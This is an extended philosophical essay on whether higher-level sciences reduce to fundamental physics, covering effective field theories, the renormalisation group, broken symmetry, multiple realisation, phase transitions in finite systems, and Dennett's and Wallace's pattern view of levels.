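In a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, Weinberg separated this "grand" reductionism from a "petty" kind, which holds that things behave as they do because of their parts. A diamond, for example, is hard because of the way its carbon atoms fit together. But Einstein explained Newton's theory of gravity with a principle about space and time, not with smaller parts. Weinberg thought only the grand kind was worth defending, and he illustrated it with the weather. A forecaster may do better by thinking about cold fronts than about molecules, but cold fronts result from the behaviour of air and water vapour, which chemistry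 and physics determine. The view therefore rules out a life force, or any law of weather independent of the laws of physics.

Weinberg could not say exactly what "explain" means here. Chemists have a method that would calculate the behaviour of any molecule from quantum mechanics, given a big enough computer and enough time. In 1987 nobody had such a method for calculating the energy levels of an iron nucleus from the theory of quarks. Most physicists were still convinced that quarks explain the nucleus "in principle", but Weinberg was "not really sure" what this meant. Some philosophers say that levels are connected by grounding, meaning that facts at one level hold in virtue of facts at a deeper one. McKenzie (2024), in *No grounds for effective theories*, argues that grounding cannot connect the levels that effective field theories (EFTs) describe.

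The argument also has a gap. The dependence of cold fronts on molecules can't by itself explain why the forecaster can ignore the molecules, because even groupings that obey no law depend completely on the lower level. A reductionist still has to explain why so much of the detail makes no difference.

### The renormalisation group as a set of bridge laws

In *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield uses the renormalisation group (RG) to explain from lower-level physics why effective theories work. He starts from Nagel's definition of reduction as deduction with the help of bridge laws, and reads it broadly. The deduction has to meet only the informal standards of mathematics and physics, and it may lead to a close relative of the higher-level theory instead of the theory itself. A bridge law may use advanced mathematics, but it can't be a million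 pages long, because nobody would learn anything from it.

An RG procedure removes short-distance detail from a high-energy theory and specifies how the constants at long distances depend on those at short distances. Butterfield therefore counts it as a set of bridge laws, which physicists can use to deduce a low-energy theory from the high-energy one. Terms of dimension greater than four shrink at longer distances, so the low-energy theory is very nearly renormalisable. The deduction is approximate because these terms never quite vanish, but it becomes more accurate as the distance grows.

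Butterfield's main point is that the same procedure works for many high-energy theories. The one-dimensional Ising chain is a simple example. Its bridge law forms a new chain from every second spin of the old one. Starting from K = 1, repeated steps bring tanh K below 0.001 once the remaining spins have a separation of 32 original sites. Starting from K = 2, where neighbouring spins agree more often, this takes a separation of 256 sites. The same rule covers every starting value of K. Butterfield says that physicists also have "a conceptually unified family" of reductions in quantum field theory.

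This family explains why renormalisable theories describe the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces so well. Before the 1970s, physicists generally required an acceptable theory to be renormalisable, and the success of such theories seemed fortunate. On the RG account, physicists should have expected that success, because theories of a very broad class look renormalisable at low enough energies. Butterfield concedes that no single procedure covers every possible theory and that many of the proofs are not rigorous.

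Butterfield (2026) repeated the argument in *Renormalisation and Realism*, a June talk in Vienna, and stressed that the lower-level theory need not be fundamental. As he had noted in 2014, there might be no fundamental quantum field theory, only a tower of EFTs, each accurate in its own range of energies. The RG could still provide a reduction within each EFT, from the top of its energy range to the bottom. This makes Butterfield's claim safer than Weinberg's but also weaker, because the many downward explanations in such a tower need not meet at a common source.

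### Bain's objections

In 2013 the philosopher Jonathan Bain denied that effective field theories reduce to their high-energy theories in Nagel's sense, partly because of how physicists construct them. Physicists approximate, use heuristic reasoning, and have to identify the right high-level variables. Bain concluded that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to rewrite these steps as a derivation. Butterfield replies that many such constructions already are derivations by the standards of physicists and mathematicians. Finding a bridge law may take insight, he argues, but so does finding a proof, and that doesn't count against the proof.

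Bain also argued that an EFT is not part of its high-energy theory, because the two have different dynamical laws and therefore different theorems. On his reading of Nagel, reduction requires the EFT to be part of the high-energy theory. Butterfield answers that the lower-level theory has to imply only a corrected version of the higher-level one, within a margin of error. He uses Nagel's own example of Galileo's law, which Newton's theory surely reduces even though the two strictly disagree.

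Fermi's theory of the weak force is a good test of this reply. It has no W boson, so its laws differ from the Standard Model's, as Bain says. But physicists can use the Standard Model to calculate the error this causes, which is about one part in a million for the muon's decay rate. A derivation that also gives the size of the old theory's error seems a better reduction than one that only reproduces the old theory.

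Bain's point about construction is stronger for the low-energy theory of pions, whose coefficients physicists usually take from experiment. They have good reason to think that this theory can be fully derived from the theory of quarks and gluons, but they have only part of the derivation. In *Whence the Effectiveness of Effective Field Theories?*, Franklin (2018) thinks Bain's arguments show only that people cannot derive certain EFTs in practice, which does not bear on why those theories work.

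Butterfield thanks Bain for their correspondence and adds, "I believe we now agree". If so, the dispute was largely about how strictly to read "reduction". On a strict reading, even Galileo's law fails to reduce. The broad reading still excludes a higher-level law that conflicts with the lower-level theory by more than the margin of error, or one that would need an endless list as its bridge law.

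### Explaining autonomy from below

Alexander Franklin agrees with Butterfield that lower-level physics explains why effective theories work, but he doubts that the RG itself provides the explanation. Many possible high-energy theories lead to the same low-energy theory, but at most one of them describes our world, so their convergence does not explain why that theory behaves as it does. In a comparison Franklin borrows from the philosopher Larry Laudan, someone who asks why Olympic runners are faster than high school runners might be told about the selection trials or about the athletes' bodies. The RG is like the trials, since it explains why renormalisable theories are so common. To explain the success of a particular theory, Franklin looks at its masses and interaction strengths and how they change with scale. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because physicists use the RG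 to calculate those changes.

More importantly, Franklin distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A theory has autonomy from microstates if its predictions hold whatever the small parts are doing. For example, we can predict the path of a dropped bouncy ball from a few properties, such as its mass and springiness, without knowing how its molecules are moving. But a bag of bouncy balls and tacks may or may not bounce, depending on how its contents lie, so someone who can't see inside can give only probabilities. A theory has a stronger property, autonomy from microlaws, if its predictions would stay the same even if the lower-level laws or constants were different.

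An effective theory can work without the stronger property. In one of Franklin's examples, interaction with a 163 GeV particle corrects the mass of a 125 GeV particle by about 1%. If the lighter particle's mass were 30 GeV, the correction would be 140%. Sensitivity can be much greater when the scales are further apart. In a case from the philosopher Porter Williams, changing a high-energy constant in its twentieth decimal place changes the low-energy value by a factor of 100 million.

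Physicists call such theories unnatural but can still use them to make predictions. The high-energy constants are the same in every experiment, so physicists only need to measure their low-energy counterparts. The top quark's effect on the weight of steel is a milder example. Steel would have a different weight if the top quark's properties were different, but those properties are the same in every bridge.

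Franklin, in *Why Aren't All Scientists Physicists?*, turns this into a method for other sciences, which involves finding an effective theory, identifying the details it leaves out, and looking for whatever makes those details irrelevant. Traffic researchers predict jams from flow, density and average speed. They can ignore the positions of individual cars and the aggressiveness of the drivers because roads and traffic laws restrict what drivers do. If people could drive across the fields, the predictions would fail. In particle physics, the details can be ignored because the relevant interactions weaken at longer distances. According to Franklin (2022), nerve signals do not depend on the movements of individual ions because of gated ion channels, which are pores in the cell membrane that open and close.

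With explanations like these, a reductionist can say why not all scientists should be physicists. Ecologists can study how lions hunt gazelles without any cell biology because something at the lower level makes the cells' details irrelevant. This is the best answer to the gap in Weinberg's argument, but it is complete in only some cases. Franklin identifies the relevant structure for particles, traffic and nerves, but for lions and gazelles he asserts only that there is one. The traffic explanation also goes down only to roads and rules, far above particle physics. In *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument*, Franklin (2021) also accepts that many successful models combine features from very different scales, which undermines a naive picture of sharply separated levels.

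### Explanations on loan

An effective theory might predict a phenomenon without explaining it. King (2025), in the draft *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, sets out conditions under which it does both. Suppose a detailed model explains some phenomenon. A simpler model also explains it if the phenomenon still follows from the simpler model, and if one can get from the detailed model to the simpler one purely by abstraction.

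Abstraction here means leaving out details (such as a pendulum's colour), rounding numbers, and treating many things as one, as when temperature replaces the energies of individual molecules. The detailed model provides evidence that these simplifications are harmless, and the simpler model can then replace it. Whether a simplification is harmless depends on the question, since the mass of a pendulum's string may matter a good deal for some calculations but not for others.

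King lists four situations in which this justification fails. Scientists may not know the deeper theory, they may be unable to derive the phenomenon from it, it may not explain the phenomenon, or the simpler model may need extra assumptions to recover the phenomenon. The justification works for Fermi's theory when applied to muon decay, because the Standard Model explains the decay and shows that leaving out the W is harmless. It fails for the extension of the Standard Model with 2,499 dimension-six terms, because those terms represent the effects of unknown particles, so there is no established deeper explanation to justify it. King compares the attempt to enhancing a grainy photograph, which nobody can do without inventing detail.

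On this account, Fermi's theory could not stand in for a deeper theory in 1933, because nobody had one, although physicists now use nearly the same equations to explain muon decay. King does not conclude that the theory explained nothing then, because his conditions are sufficient for explanation but not necessary. He also treats the Standard Model as explanatory in its own right, because it is so precise and covers so many phenomena, even though it is probably an effective theory too. If one effective theory can explain without a known theory beneath it, others might do so within their own ranges. King shows how an explanation can still work when it leaves out lower-level detail, but not that every higher-level explanation depends on a lower-level theory for its explanatory power.

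### Maps with levels and a territory without them

In *Reductionism*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives a blunter version of the reductionist case, arguing that the world has only one level and that multiple levels exist only in our models of it. An engineer's computer model of a Boeing 747 may contain nothing that represents a quark. The aeroplane still consists of quarks and other particles, and engineers leave them out because no computer could simulate them all. Yudkowsky holds that a quark-level model, if anyone could run it, would predict the flight better than the aerodynamic model does. It would not need to represent the wings separately, because the positions of the particles would imply the position of the wings.

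In *Hand vs Fingers*, Yudkowsky jokes that scientists have measured the forces on a cup from the fingers, thumb and palm, and found no force left over for the hand. The hand does pick up the cup, because it is the fingers, thumb and palm. People who don't know how two descriptions fit together can imagine one being true without the other, but this reflects a gap in their knowledge rather than a real separation between the hand and its parts.

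One reader objected that the reductionist view makes no difference to what anyone should expect to observe, and that reality might just as well have many levels. Another answered that lower-level models are more accurate, which would be odd if the levels were equally basic. A third disagreed with the second, citing the renormalization group. This reader argued that lower-level effects average out, so infinitely many theories of the very small are compatible with a plane that flies. The same reader added that nobody could discover quarks by measuring tennis balls, and that physicists can never be sure they have reached the lowest level.

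The renormalization-group reply is right that people can infer only a limited amount about the lower level from higher-level observations. Muon decay, for example, fixed only the ratio of the W's coupling to its mass. But the existence of many possible lower levels doesn't make a theory of the actual one less accurate. The Standard Model is slightly more accurate than Fermi's theory for muon decay and vastly more accurate at 300 GeV, where Fermi's theory fails. Yudkowsky's main claim is that an aeroplane has no forces beyond those of its particles, and this is compatible with its behaviour being insensitive to the details of quarks.

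The RG does expose a weakness in the claim that people use several levels for computational reasons. Limited computing power explains why engineers want a simpler model, but not why an accurate one exists. In the four-state system, anyone can group the states as {1,3} and {2,4}, but no law for those groups holds across all four states. People choose how to simplify a system, but which simplified models can predict anything depends on the system itself.

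### One law with many bases

Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued in the 1970s that multiple realisation prevents reduction. A higher-level property is multiply realised if it has different lower-level bases in different systems. If creatures with very different nervous systems can all feel pain, no single physical property corresponds to pain, and a bridge law linking pain to physical properties would have to list many alternatives. Physics has its own examples. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Reductionism* pointed out that the statistical mechanics of gases hardly changed when physicists replaced the hard-ball model of atoms with quantum mechanics. Butterfield also counts universality as multiple realisation, as when water and iron behave similarly near their critical points.

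Drawing on a 1999 reply by the philosopher Elliott Sober, Butterfield does not think this blocks reduction. A lower-level theory can still explain each case, even if some people prefer an explanation that covers them all. The four-state system supports this. Sixteen different sets of transitions produce the same swap between groups. Once the groups are defined, each set implies the swap, and the existence of the other fifteen does not weaken that derivation.

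In the four-state case, the lower level also explains why the sixteen sets of transitions agree. This addresses the more serious version of the objection, that sixteen separate derivations would make their agreement look like a coincidence. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible sets, the swap occurs in exactly those where states 1 and 2 each lead to 3 or 4, and states 3 and 4 each lead to 1 or 2. Each state therefore has two options, which gives 2⁴ = 16 sets. Once someone has chosen the groups, this shared feature is a fact about the transitions.

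The renormalization group does the same for fluids and magnets by separating the few features they share from the differences that matter less and less at larger scales. Robert Batterman has long argued that such explanations fit Nagel's account of reduction badly because they involve infinite limits.

Franklin points out that multiple realisation works differently for EFTs. Water and iron both exist, so there is a real similarity to explain. But most of the high-energy theories that would lead to the Standard Model describe worlds that don't exist. The range of possible theories shows how little low-energy data reveal about the deeper theory, but it doesn't mean the Standard Model is actually realised in many ways.

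Multiple realisation remains a serious problem for reduction where nobody has found what the different bases share. Batterman has suggested that RG-style reasoning might eventually explain the autonomy of properties such as pain. In physics this reasoning works because physicists can write down each system's constants and calculate how they change with scale, but nobody has yet carried out the proposal for pain.

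## The pluralist case that each level has laws of its own

Philip Anderson argued against Weinberg's accelerator in 1987, but he agreed with Weinberg that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) called this the reductionist hypothesis and accepted it, but he rejected the constructionist hypothesis, which holds that someone who knew the fundamental laws could reconstruct the universe from them.

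Anderson was replying to the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which uses known laws to explain phenomena. Weisskopf counted the physics of solids, and perhaps biology, as extensive. Anderson listed the sciences from particle physics through chemistry and cell biology to the social sciences, so that the things each science studies obey the laws of the one before it. He thought each science still required new laws and concepts, and as much creativity as the one before. He denied that psychology is applied biology or that biology is applied chemistry.

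### Broken symmetry

Anderson's main evidence came from molecules and crystals. Chemists describe ammonia as a pyramid with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top and three positively charged hydrogen atoms at the base. Such a molecule has an electric dipole, with one end negative and the other positive. But Anderson had learned as a student that nothing in a stationary state, one that doesn't change over time, can have a dipole. A stationary state must have the same symmetry as the laws of motion, and the laws that govern ammonia don't distinguish left from right.

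Both descriptions are correct, because the pyramid is not a stationary state. The nitrogen atom tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times per second, turning the molecule inside out. The stationary state is an equal combination of the pyramid and its mirror image, and has no dipole.

Heavier molecules invert more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy as ammonia and inverts at a tenth of the frequency. Phosphorus trifluoride ought to invert eventually, but nobody had observed it. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts in practice, so the sugar that living things make stays either left-handed or right-handed. In some crystals the charges line up in one of two opposite directions, and a spontaneous switch would take far longer than the age of the universe.

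A large system therefore usually has less symmetry than the laws that govern it, which physicists call broken symmetry. One effect is that solids are rigid. The atoms of a crystal keep fixed positions relative to one another, so a push on one end moves the whole body. Anderson explained superconductivity, in which a metal conducts electricity without resistance, as a less obvious kind of rigidity. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone succeeded.

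That delay is good evidence about how scientists make discoveries, but weaker evidence about what the laws imply. Anderson thought that deriving the shape of an atomic nucleus from the fundamental laws would require "two impossible things", namely solving a problem with infinitely many particles and then applying the answer to a finite nucleus. Physicists have since calculated how light nuclei such as beryllium-8 rotate from the forces between protons and neutrons. But they knew what pattern to look for, because earlier physicists had pictured some nuclei as spinning footballs.

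Castellani points out that Weinberg also accepted emergence, and that he and Anderson disagreed mainly about what emergence implies about which sciences are fundamental. The question of which sciences are fundamental affected who received public money. In 1993, Congress cancelled the particle accelerator that Weinberg had argued for.

In *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, Ellis (2020) goes further than Anderson and argues that broken symmetry produces strong emergence. Ellis quotes the physicist Anthony Leggett, who wrote that supposed derivations of solid-state physics from microscopic principles "are almost all bogus". Leggett's example was Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage. In his view, physicists derive it using approximations they would hardly have thought of without knowing the answer. Physicists derive superconductivity by considering electrons near the Fermi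 surface, the boundary between occupied and empty states of motion. Ellis similarly argues that they can learn about this surface only from the higher-level theory.

This argument doesn't establish strong emergence, because a useful concept that people need experiments to discover may still be definable at the lower level. If electrons didn't interact, for example, quantum mechanics alone would imply a Fermi surface. No two electrons can occupy the same state, so they fill the states of lowest energy, and the occupied states form a sphere whose radius depends only on how densely the electrons are packed. It is much harder to show that such a surface survives in a real metal, where electrons do interact.

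### Exact results from messy materials

Robert Laughlin and David Pines based their case on measurements that are far more precise than any calculation of the materials involved. Their 2000 paper, *The Theory of Everything*, gives a single equation for electrons and atomic nuclei that covers almost everything in daily life except light and gravity. The equation contains only the particles' charges and masses and Planck's constant, but it is hard to solve for many particles. If a computer needs 100 numbers to store the quantum state of one particle, it needs 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, for ten. Laughlin and Pines concluded that no computer would ever solve the equation accurately for many more than ten particles. A quantum computer could avoid this memory limit, because the number of quantum bits it needs grows only in proportion to the number of particles.

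Yet some experiments on large pieces of matter give simple combinations of fundamental constants. One involves the magnetic flux through a superconducting ring, which is the strength of the magnetic field multiplied by the area it passes through. The electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and all the pairs share one quantum wave. After a full circuit of the ring, the wave must match up with itself, so its phase must change by a whole number n of cycles, or 2πn. Deep inside a thick ring, where no current flows, a flux Φ changes the phase by 2πΦ × 2e/h, where 2e is the charge of a pair and h is Planck's constant. Therefore

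Φ = nh/2e.

The result doesn't depend on the ring's size, shape or chemical composition. In 1987 physicists found the same unit of flux in newly discovered copper-oxide superconductors, without knowing why the electrons in them form pairs.

The quantum Hall effect is another example. It occurs when a current flows through a very cold, thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field. The voltage across the layer, divided by the current along it, is h/(ne²), where h is Planck's constant, e is the electron's charge and n is a whole number. For n = 1 this is about 25,812.807 ohms. In 2011 metrologists compared a device made of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, with one made of gallium arsenide. Their resistances agreed to within about one part in ten billion, even though the devices contained different atoms and defects.

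According to Crowther's *Decoupling emergence and reduction in physics*, a theory can be most accurate about effects that depend only on a broken symmetry. BCS, the standard theory of superconductivity, ignores most of the forces between electrons, and many of its predictions are off by several per cent. But its predictions for the Josephson effect, which occurs at a junction between two superconductors, are accurate to a few parts per million. These predictions depend only on which symmetry the superconductor breaks, so any theory with the same broken symmetry makes the same ones.

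Laughlin and Pines argued that approximate calculations can't predict exact results, so the exactness must come from "higher organizing principles". The principle is broken symmetry for the superconducting ring and localisation, in which defects trap some of the electrons, for the Hall effect. They claimed that these effects would remain exact even if the underlying equation were different, and they called a state of matter with this insensitivity a quantum protectorate. In an insulating crystal, for instance, the lowest-energy vibrations are always sound waves, so nobody can learn much about the crystal's atoms from them. They suspected that the Standard Model might be a similar low-energy description of something unknown. Laughlin later claimed, in *A Different Universe*, that physical law follows from collective behaviour and not the other way round.

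The evidence for insensitivity is excellent, but it doesn't show that the results can't be deduced. People can prove exact facts about systems they can't solve. Nobody can follow the molecules in a litre of air, but a short proof shows that their total energy stays constant if the container is isolated. The argument about the superconducting ring is also a deduction from quantum mechanics, once one assumes that electrons form pairs. In 2015 Matthew Hastings and Spyridon Michalakis proved the quantisation of Hall conductance for a large class of models of interacting electrons. They assumed an energy gap above the lowest state and showed that, as the system gets wider, the deviation from the exact value shrinks faster than any inverse power of its width. Such proofs use the lower-level theory to explain why an effect is the same in so many materials. When physicists can't show that a particular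 material meets the assumptions, they still have to rely on experiments.

### Laws about kinds that physics doesn't have

Outside physics, the physical systems that follow a higher-level law may have much less in common than two superconductors do. The main example in Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) is Gresham's law in economics, which says that bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and keep the sound ones. Every payment is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, others banknotes, and others signing a cheque. A physical description of all payments would be a long list of alternatives that would have to include every currency people could ever invent.

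Fodor argued that such a list is not a natural kind, meaning a class that appears in a law. No science has a law about the class of events in which something moves to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, for example. Strict reduction requires each kind in economics to correspond to a kind in physics, and Fodor thought this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He accepted a weaker view, token physicalism, which holds that every event a science describes is a physical event. On this view, two payments can both be physical events without belonging to the same physical kind.

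This view also explains why higher-level laws can have exceptions when the laws of physics have none. If money had only one physical basis, any exception to Gresham's law would require an exception in physics or in the bridge laws. But if money has many physical bases, some may not produce the usual result. In the four-state system, the rule "a system in {2,4} moves to {1,3}" holds for state 4 but not for state 2. The transitions between the four states explain this exception and have no exceptions themselves. An economist could avoid exceptions by stating a separate law for each currency, but would then have no law covering money in general.

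Fodor concluded that there are many sciences because of "the way the world is put together", not because particles are too small to see. Even someone who could watch every neuron would need psychology if different neural structures performed the same psychological function. This contradicts Yudkowsky's view that people use several levels only because their computing power is limited.

Sober (1999) replies in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* that one of the argument's premises implies a form of reductionism. Fodor himself wrote that the main point of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws, which is close to what Franklin asks of a reductionist. Fodor and Franklin disagree partly about whether a science whose kinds have no physical counterparts counts as reduced once someone knows the mechanisms.

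Fodor's argument allows very different things to obey the same law, but it doesn't explain why they do. He later asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?", and Loewer (2009) takes up that question in *Why is there anything except physics?*. Different forms of money obey the same law partly because people accept them all as payment and can compare their value. This explanation relies on facts about people, several levels above particle physics.

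### Why differences don't matter

The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that even in physics, explaining each system separately doesn't explain why different systems behave alike. In his example, someone calculates how the raindrops in each shower bend light. These calculations would explain each rainbow, but not why rainbows have the same spacing even though the drops differ in size and shape. A derivation that includes all the details of one system doesn't show which of those details could have been different without changing the result.

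In *Universality and RG Explanations*, Batterman (2017) describes universality as stability under changes to a system's make-up, and thinks this stability itself needs an explanation. For critical points, the renormalisation group (RG) explains it by showing which differences between systems shrink at larger scales.

This is a good objection to a reductionist who offers only a separate derivation for each substance, but not to one who also uses the RG, as Butterfield does. The harder part of Batterman's argument concerns infinity.

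### Boiling in a finite kettle

Physicists usually define a phase transition, such as boiling or the loss of magnetism, as a point where some quantity jumps or its graph has a sharp corner. They calculate such quantities from a sum with one term for every possible arrangement of the system. Each term is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the arrangement, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. In a model magnet with finitely many spins, the sum has finitely many terms, all smooth and positive, so its logarithm, which determines the magnet's properties, is also smooth. A jump or a corner can appear only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of particles goes to infinity.

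In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, Batterman (2004) concludes that thermodynamics doesn't reduce to statistical mechanics at critical points, because the limit that connects the two theories is not regular there. The renormalization group explanation of universality also uses a fixed point at which fluctuations extend over all distances, which is possible only in an infinite system. Real systems, such as water boiling in a kettle, contain finitely many molecules. On this view, an essential part of the explanation is therefore a feature that no real system has.

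Butterfield replies that the behaviour already appears, approximately, before the limit. Consider N atomic magnets that are locked together, so that they all point up or all point down. In a magnetic field B, their average alignment after they have had time to settle is

m = tanh(NμB/kT),

where μ is the strength of one magnet. This is a smooth curve for any finite N, and only an infinite N makes it jump from −1 to +1 at B = 0. If each atom has the magnetic strength of one electron, then at room temperature a group of 100 atoms needs a field of about 4.5 teslas to raise m from 0 to 0.76. For 10²⁰ atoms the figure is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ teslas, or about a ten-trillionth of the Earth's magnetic field. An experimenter would see a jump.

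Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, reach a similar conclusion for critical points, arguing that large finite systems represent phase transitions correctly, as "incipient singularities". In a finite fluid, the singularity is smoothed out once the distance over which fluctuations are correlated reaches the size of the container. Near the critical point, that distance grows roughly as the difference from the critical temperature to the power −0.63. In a sample about a centimetre (30 million atoms) wide, the smoothing therefore sets in within roughly a trillionth of the critical temperature.

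The explanation of universality doesn't need infinitely many steps either. The fixed point at infinity helps physicists find the pattern, but the details almost disappear after a finite number of steps. Doubling the scale 25 times goes from the spacing between atoms to about a centimetre. In the three-dimensional Ising model, the irrelevant detail that fades most slowly has a scaling exponent of y ≈ −0.83, so it shrinks to less than a millionth of its original size over those 25 doublings.

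Broken symmetry raises the same problem, because strictly only an infinite system can have several separate equilibrium states. Fraser argues in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Systems* that the properties of large finite systems may explain why the standard theory works anyway. In a two-dimensional Ising magnet, for example, the magnetisation reverses when boundaries between up and down regions form and move across the magnet, which becomes exponentially less likely as the magnet gets wider. About a quarter below the critical temperature, with opposite edges joined, this increases the waiting time for a reversal by a factor of roughly 10⁵ for a grid of 10 by 10 spins and 10⁵⁰ for a grid of 100 by 100. If the basic time step is a picosecond, the small magnet reverses about every tenth of a microsecond, while the larger one takes about 10³⁸ seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷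 seconds old. Anderson's series from ammonia to crystals is also gradual, with no particular size at which the symmetry breaks.

These results favour Butterfield. The philosopher Palacios calls the thermodynamic limit a controllable approximation, which is useful but not indispensable. Physicists still have to check how quickly a finite system approaches the limit, because a result that holds only for an infinite system would not help them predict a real one. In the cases above, the approach is fast enough that no ordinary measurement could distinguish the finite system from the infinite one.

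### Emergence without a failure of reduction

Crowther defines emergence without mentioning reduction, so phase transitions could still be emergent even if physicists can derive them from finite systems. She proposes that a low-energy theory emerges from a high-energy one if it is novel and autonomous by comparison. For example, physicists describe sound in a solid at low energies using phonons, which are units of vibration that behave like particles. This low-energy theory is novel because phonons involve many atoms moving together and aren't included in the high-energy description of electrons and nuclei. It is autonomous because it depends on so little of the high-energy physics that nobody could work out that physics from it without further evidence.

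Universality is one source of autonomy, but Crowther doesn't require it. She objects that the definitions given by Batterman and by the philosopher Margaret Morrison, who relies on broken symmetry, cover only some effective field theories (EFTs) and depend on reduction failing. Her own definition can also cover Fermi's theory, even though physicists can derive that theory from the Standard Model.

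The proposal fits physics well, but it makes emergence compatible with reduction, so pluralists can no longer use emergence in this sense as an argument against reductionism. Butterfield, a reductionist about these cases, also holds that the two are compatible. Crowther is willing to give up the word "emergence" if readers prefer to keep it for cases where reduction fails.

### An endless tower of theories

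In 1993 Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber argued from EFTs that physics is a never-ending tower of theories, each with its own entities and fundamental laws, with no final theory at the bottom. As Castellani explains, they relied on two facts. Low-energy theories are very stable because heavy particles have little effect on them, and physicists who don't know the high-energy theory have to get the low-energy theory's constants from experiments.

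Neither the stability nor the need for experiments supports an endless tower of theories. The decoupling theorem is the best evidence for the stability, and it would hold whether or not another theory lay beneath the one that contains the heavy particles. The need for experiments may reflect what physicists don't know. The Standard Model later explained Fermi's constant in terms of other quantities, but physicists have to measure those too, so the explanation has moved down one level and is still incomplete.

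Castellani makes three replies. An effective field theory (EFT) could be the low-energy limit of another EFT, of an ordinary quantum field theory, or of something different, so we can't infer from its success whether a final theory exists. A low-energy theory may be all anyone needs at low energies, but the high-energy theory can still be more fundamental in another respect. And because physicists can match the constants of neighbouring theories, bottom-up reconstruction remains possible in principle. She therefore rejects Schweber's claim that EFTs vindicate Anderson's 1972 views.

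The same replies prevent a reductionist from using EFTs to prove that there is a final theory. Rivat and Grinbaum (2019), in *Philosophical Foundations of Effective Field Theories*, survey the debate and find that EFTs give no convincing reason to adopt an anti-reductionist picture of physics or to give up the search for a final theory. They regard effective theories as indispensable to current research, a more modest claim than either side makes.

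### Several tools for the same physics

Hartmann defends a pluralism that doesn't depend on whether the tower of EFTs ends. He argues that physicists need fundamental theories, EFTs and simpler models of particular phenomena, because each serves some purposes better than the others do. EFTs apply more widely than the simpler models, and they give a more concrete picture of what happens at a given energy than a fundamental theory does.

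One of his examples is the scattering of light by light. In 1935 Werner Heisenberg wrote to Wolfgang Pauli about the theory of electrons and light, "We know that everything is wrong." He thought physicists should work out the theory's consequences to learn how to improve it. The next year he and Hans Euler published a low-energy version that contained only electric and magnetic fields. Symmetry determined the form of the first correction to the ordinary equations of electromagnetism, except for two constants, which Euler had found by calculating a special case with the full theory and comparing the results.

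Physicists already knew that some materials respond to strong fields in a way that isn't proportional to the field. Euler and Heisenberg treated empty space as if it were such a material, which gave them an intuitive picture of how two beams of light could affect each other, though the numbers in their formula came from the deeper theory. Physicists still use the formula, although they have had a reliable theory of electrons and light since the late 1940s.

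## The pattern view, on which a level earns its place by predicting from less information

Hartmann defends higher-level theories because physicists find them useful. On the pattern view, the right kind of usefulness also makes a level legitimate. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs exist, since people constantly use them to predict one another's behaviour but may never find them as separate structures in the brain. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that help physicists describe real forces. Being well defined isn't enough, since "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, is as well defined as a centre of gravity but has no use in science.

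### Compression and prediction

Dennett's simplest example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A computer then changes some of the dots at random. Someone could send the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and listing the errors. If nine dots are wrong, the list of errors takes about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to pick out a dot. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the errors needs about 730 bits, which is still fewer than 900. If every dot has an even chance of being wrong, describing the bars saves no bits and the bars are invisible.

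For Dennett, a pattern is real if the data has a description shorter than a full list of the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The same data can contain several real patterns. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern that is often wrong. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but must calculate much more. Both make money, and Jones may make more by placing more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no basis for calling one pattern real and the other an illusion. *Computational Mechanics*, a mathematical study of patterns and prediction, describes Dennett's emergent patterns as ones that greatly reduce complexity for a small loss of accuracy, but notes that his account lacks mathematical detail.

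Predicting from a higher level can take far less information and calculation. Dennett imagines a grid of trillions of cells, each switching on or off according to its neighbours, arranged to work as a chess computer. Someone who knew this could predict the next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction would fail if the program played badly or if stray cells disrupted the machine.

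This example also shows that a model can predict without being a compressed version of the fine-grained detail. A compressed file lets someone recover every dot, but nobody can recover the cells from the chess position, or the molecules of a gas from its pressure. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists undermines Dennett's reading of higher-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour. A higher-level model may be short because it leaves most things out, so its brevity is evidence of a pattern only if it also predicts something.

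### Patterns in physics

In *Everett and Structure*, Wallace (2002) turned the idea into a rule for physics, which he named Dennett's criterion. Under this criterion, a higher-level object is a pattern that counts as real to the extent that theories containing it explain and predict well. His example is a tiger. Using its molecules to predict how it hunts would mean solving about 10³⁵ equations at once. A biologist can describe the tiger using cells, and a zoologist using prey and camouflage. Each step up adds a small risk of error but makes prediction vastly easier. Wallace also thinks moving up a level improves the explanation, because the zoologist's account would still hold if the tiger had different insides.

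In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), Wallace applies the criterion to a box of fluid. Physicists freely introduce new higher-level objects, but they expect the theory of those objects to be both useful and derived or constructed from lower-level physics. This makes Wallace's version more compatible with reduction than Fodor's pluralism. It also makes the criterion less dependent on people's interests, because although people decide what is useful, it is a mathematical fact about the atoms whether a few combinations of their variables approximately follow their own equations.

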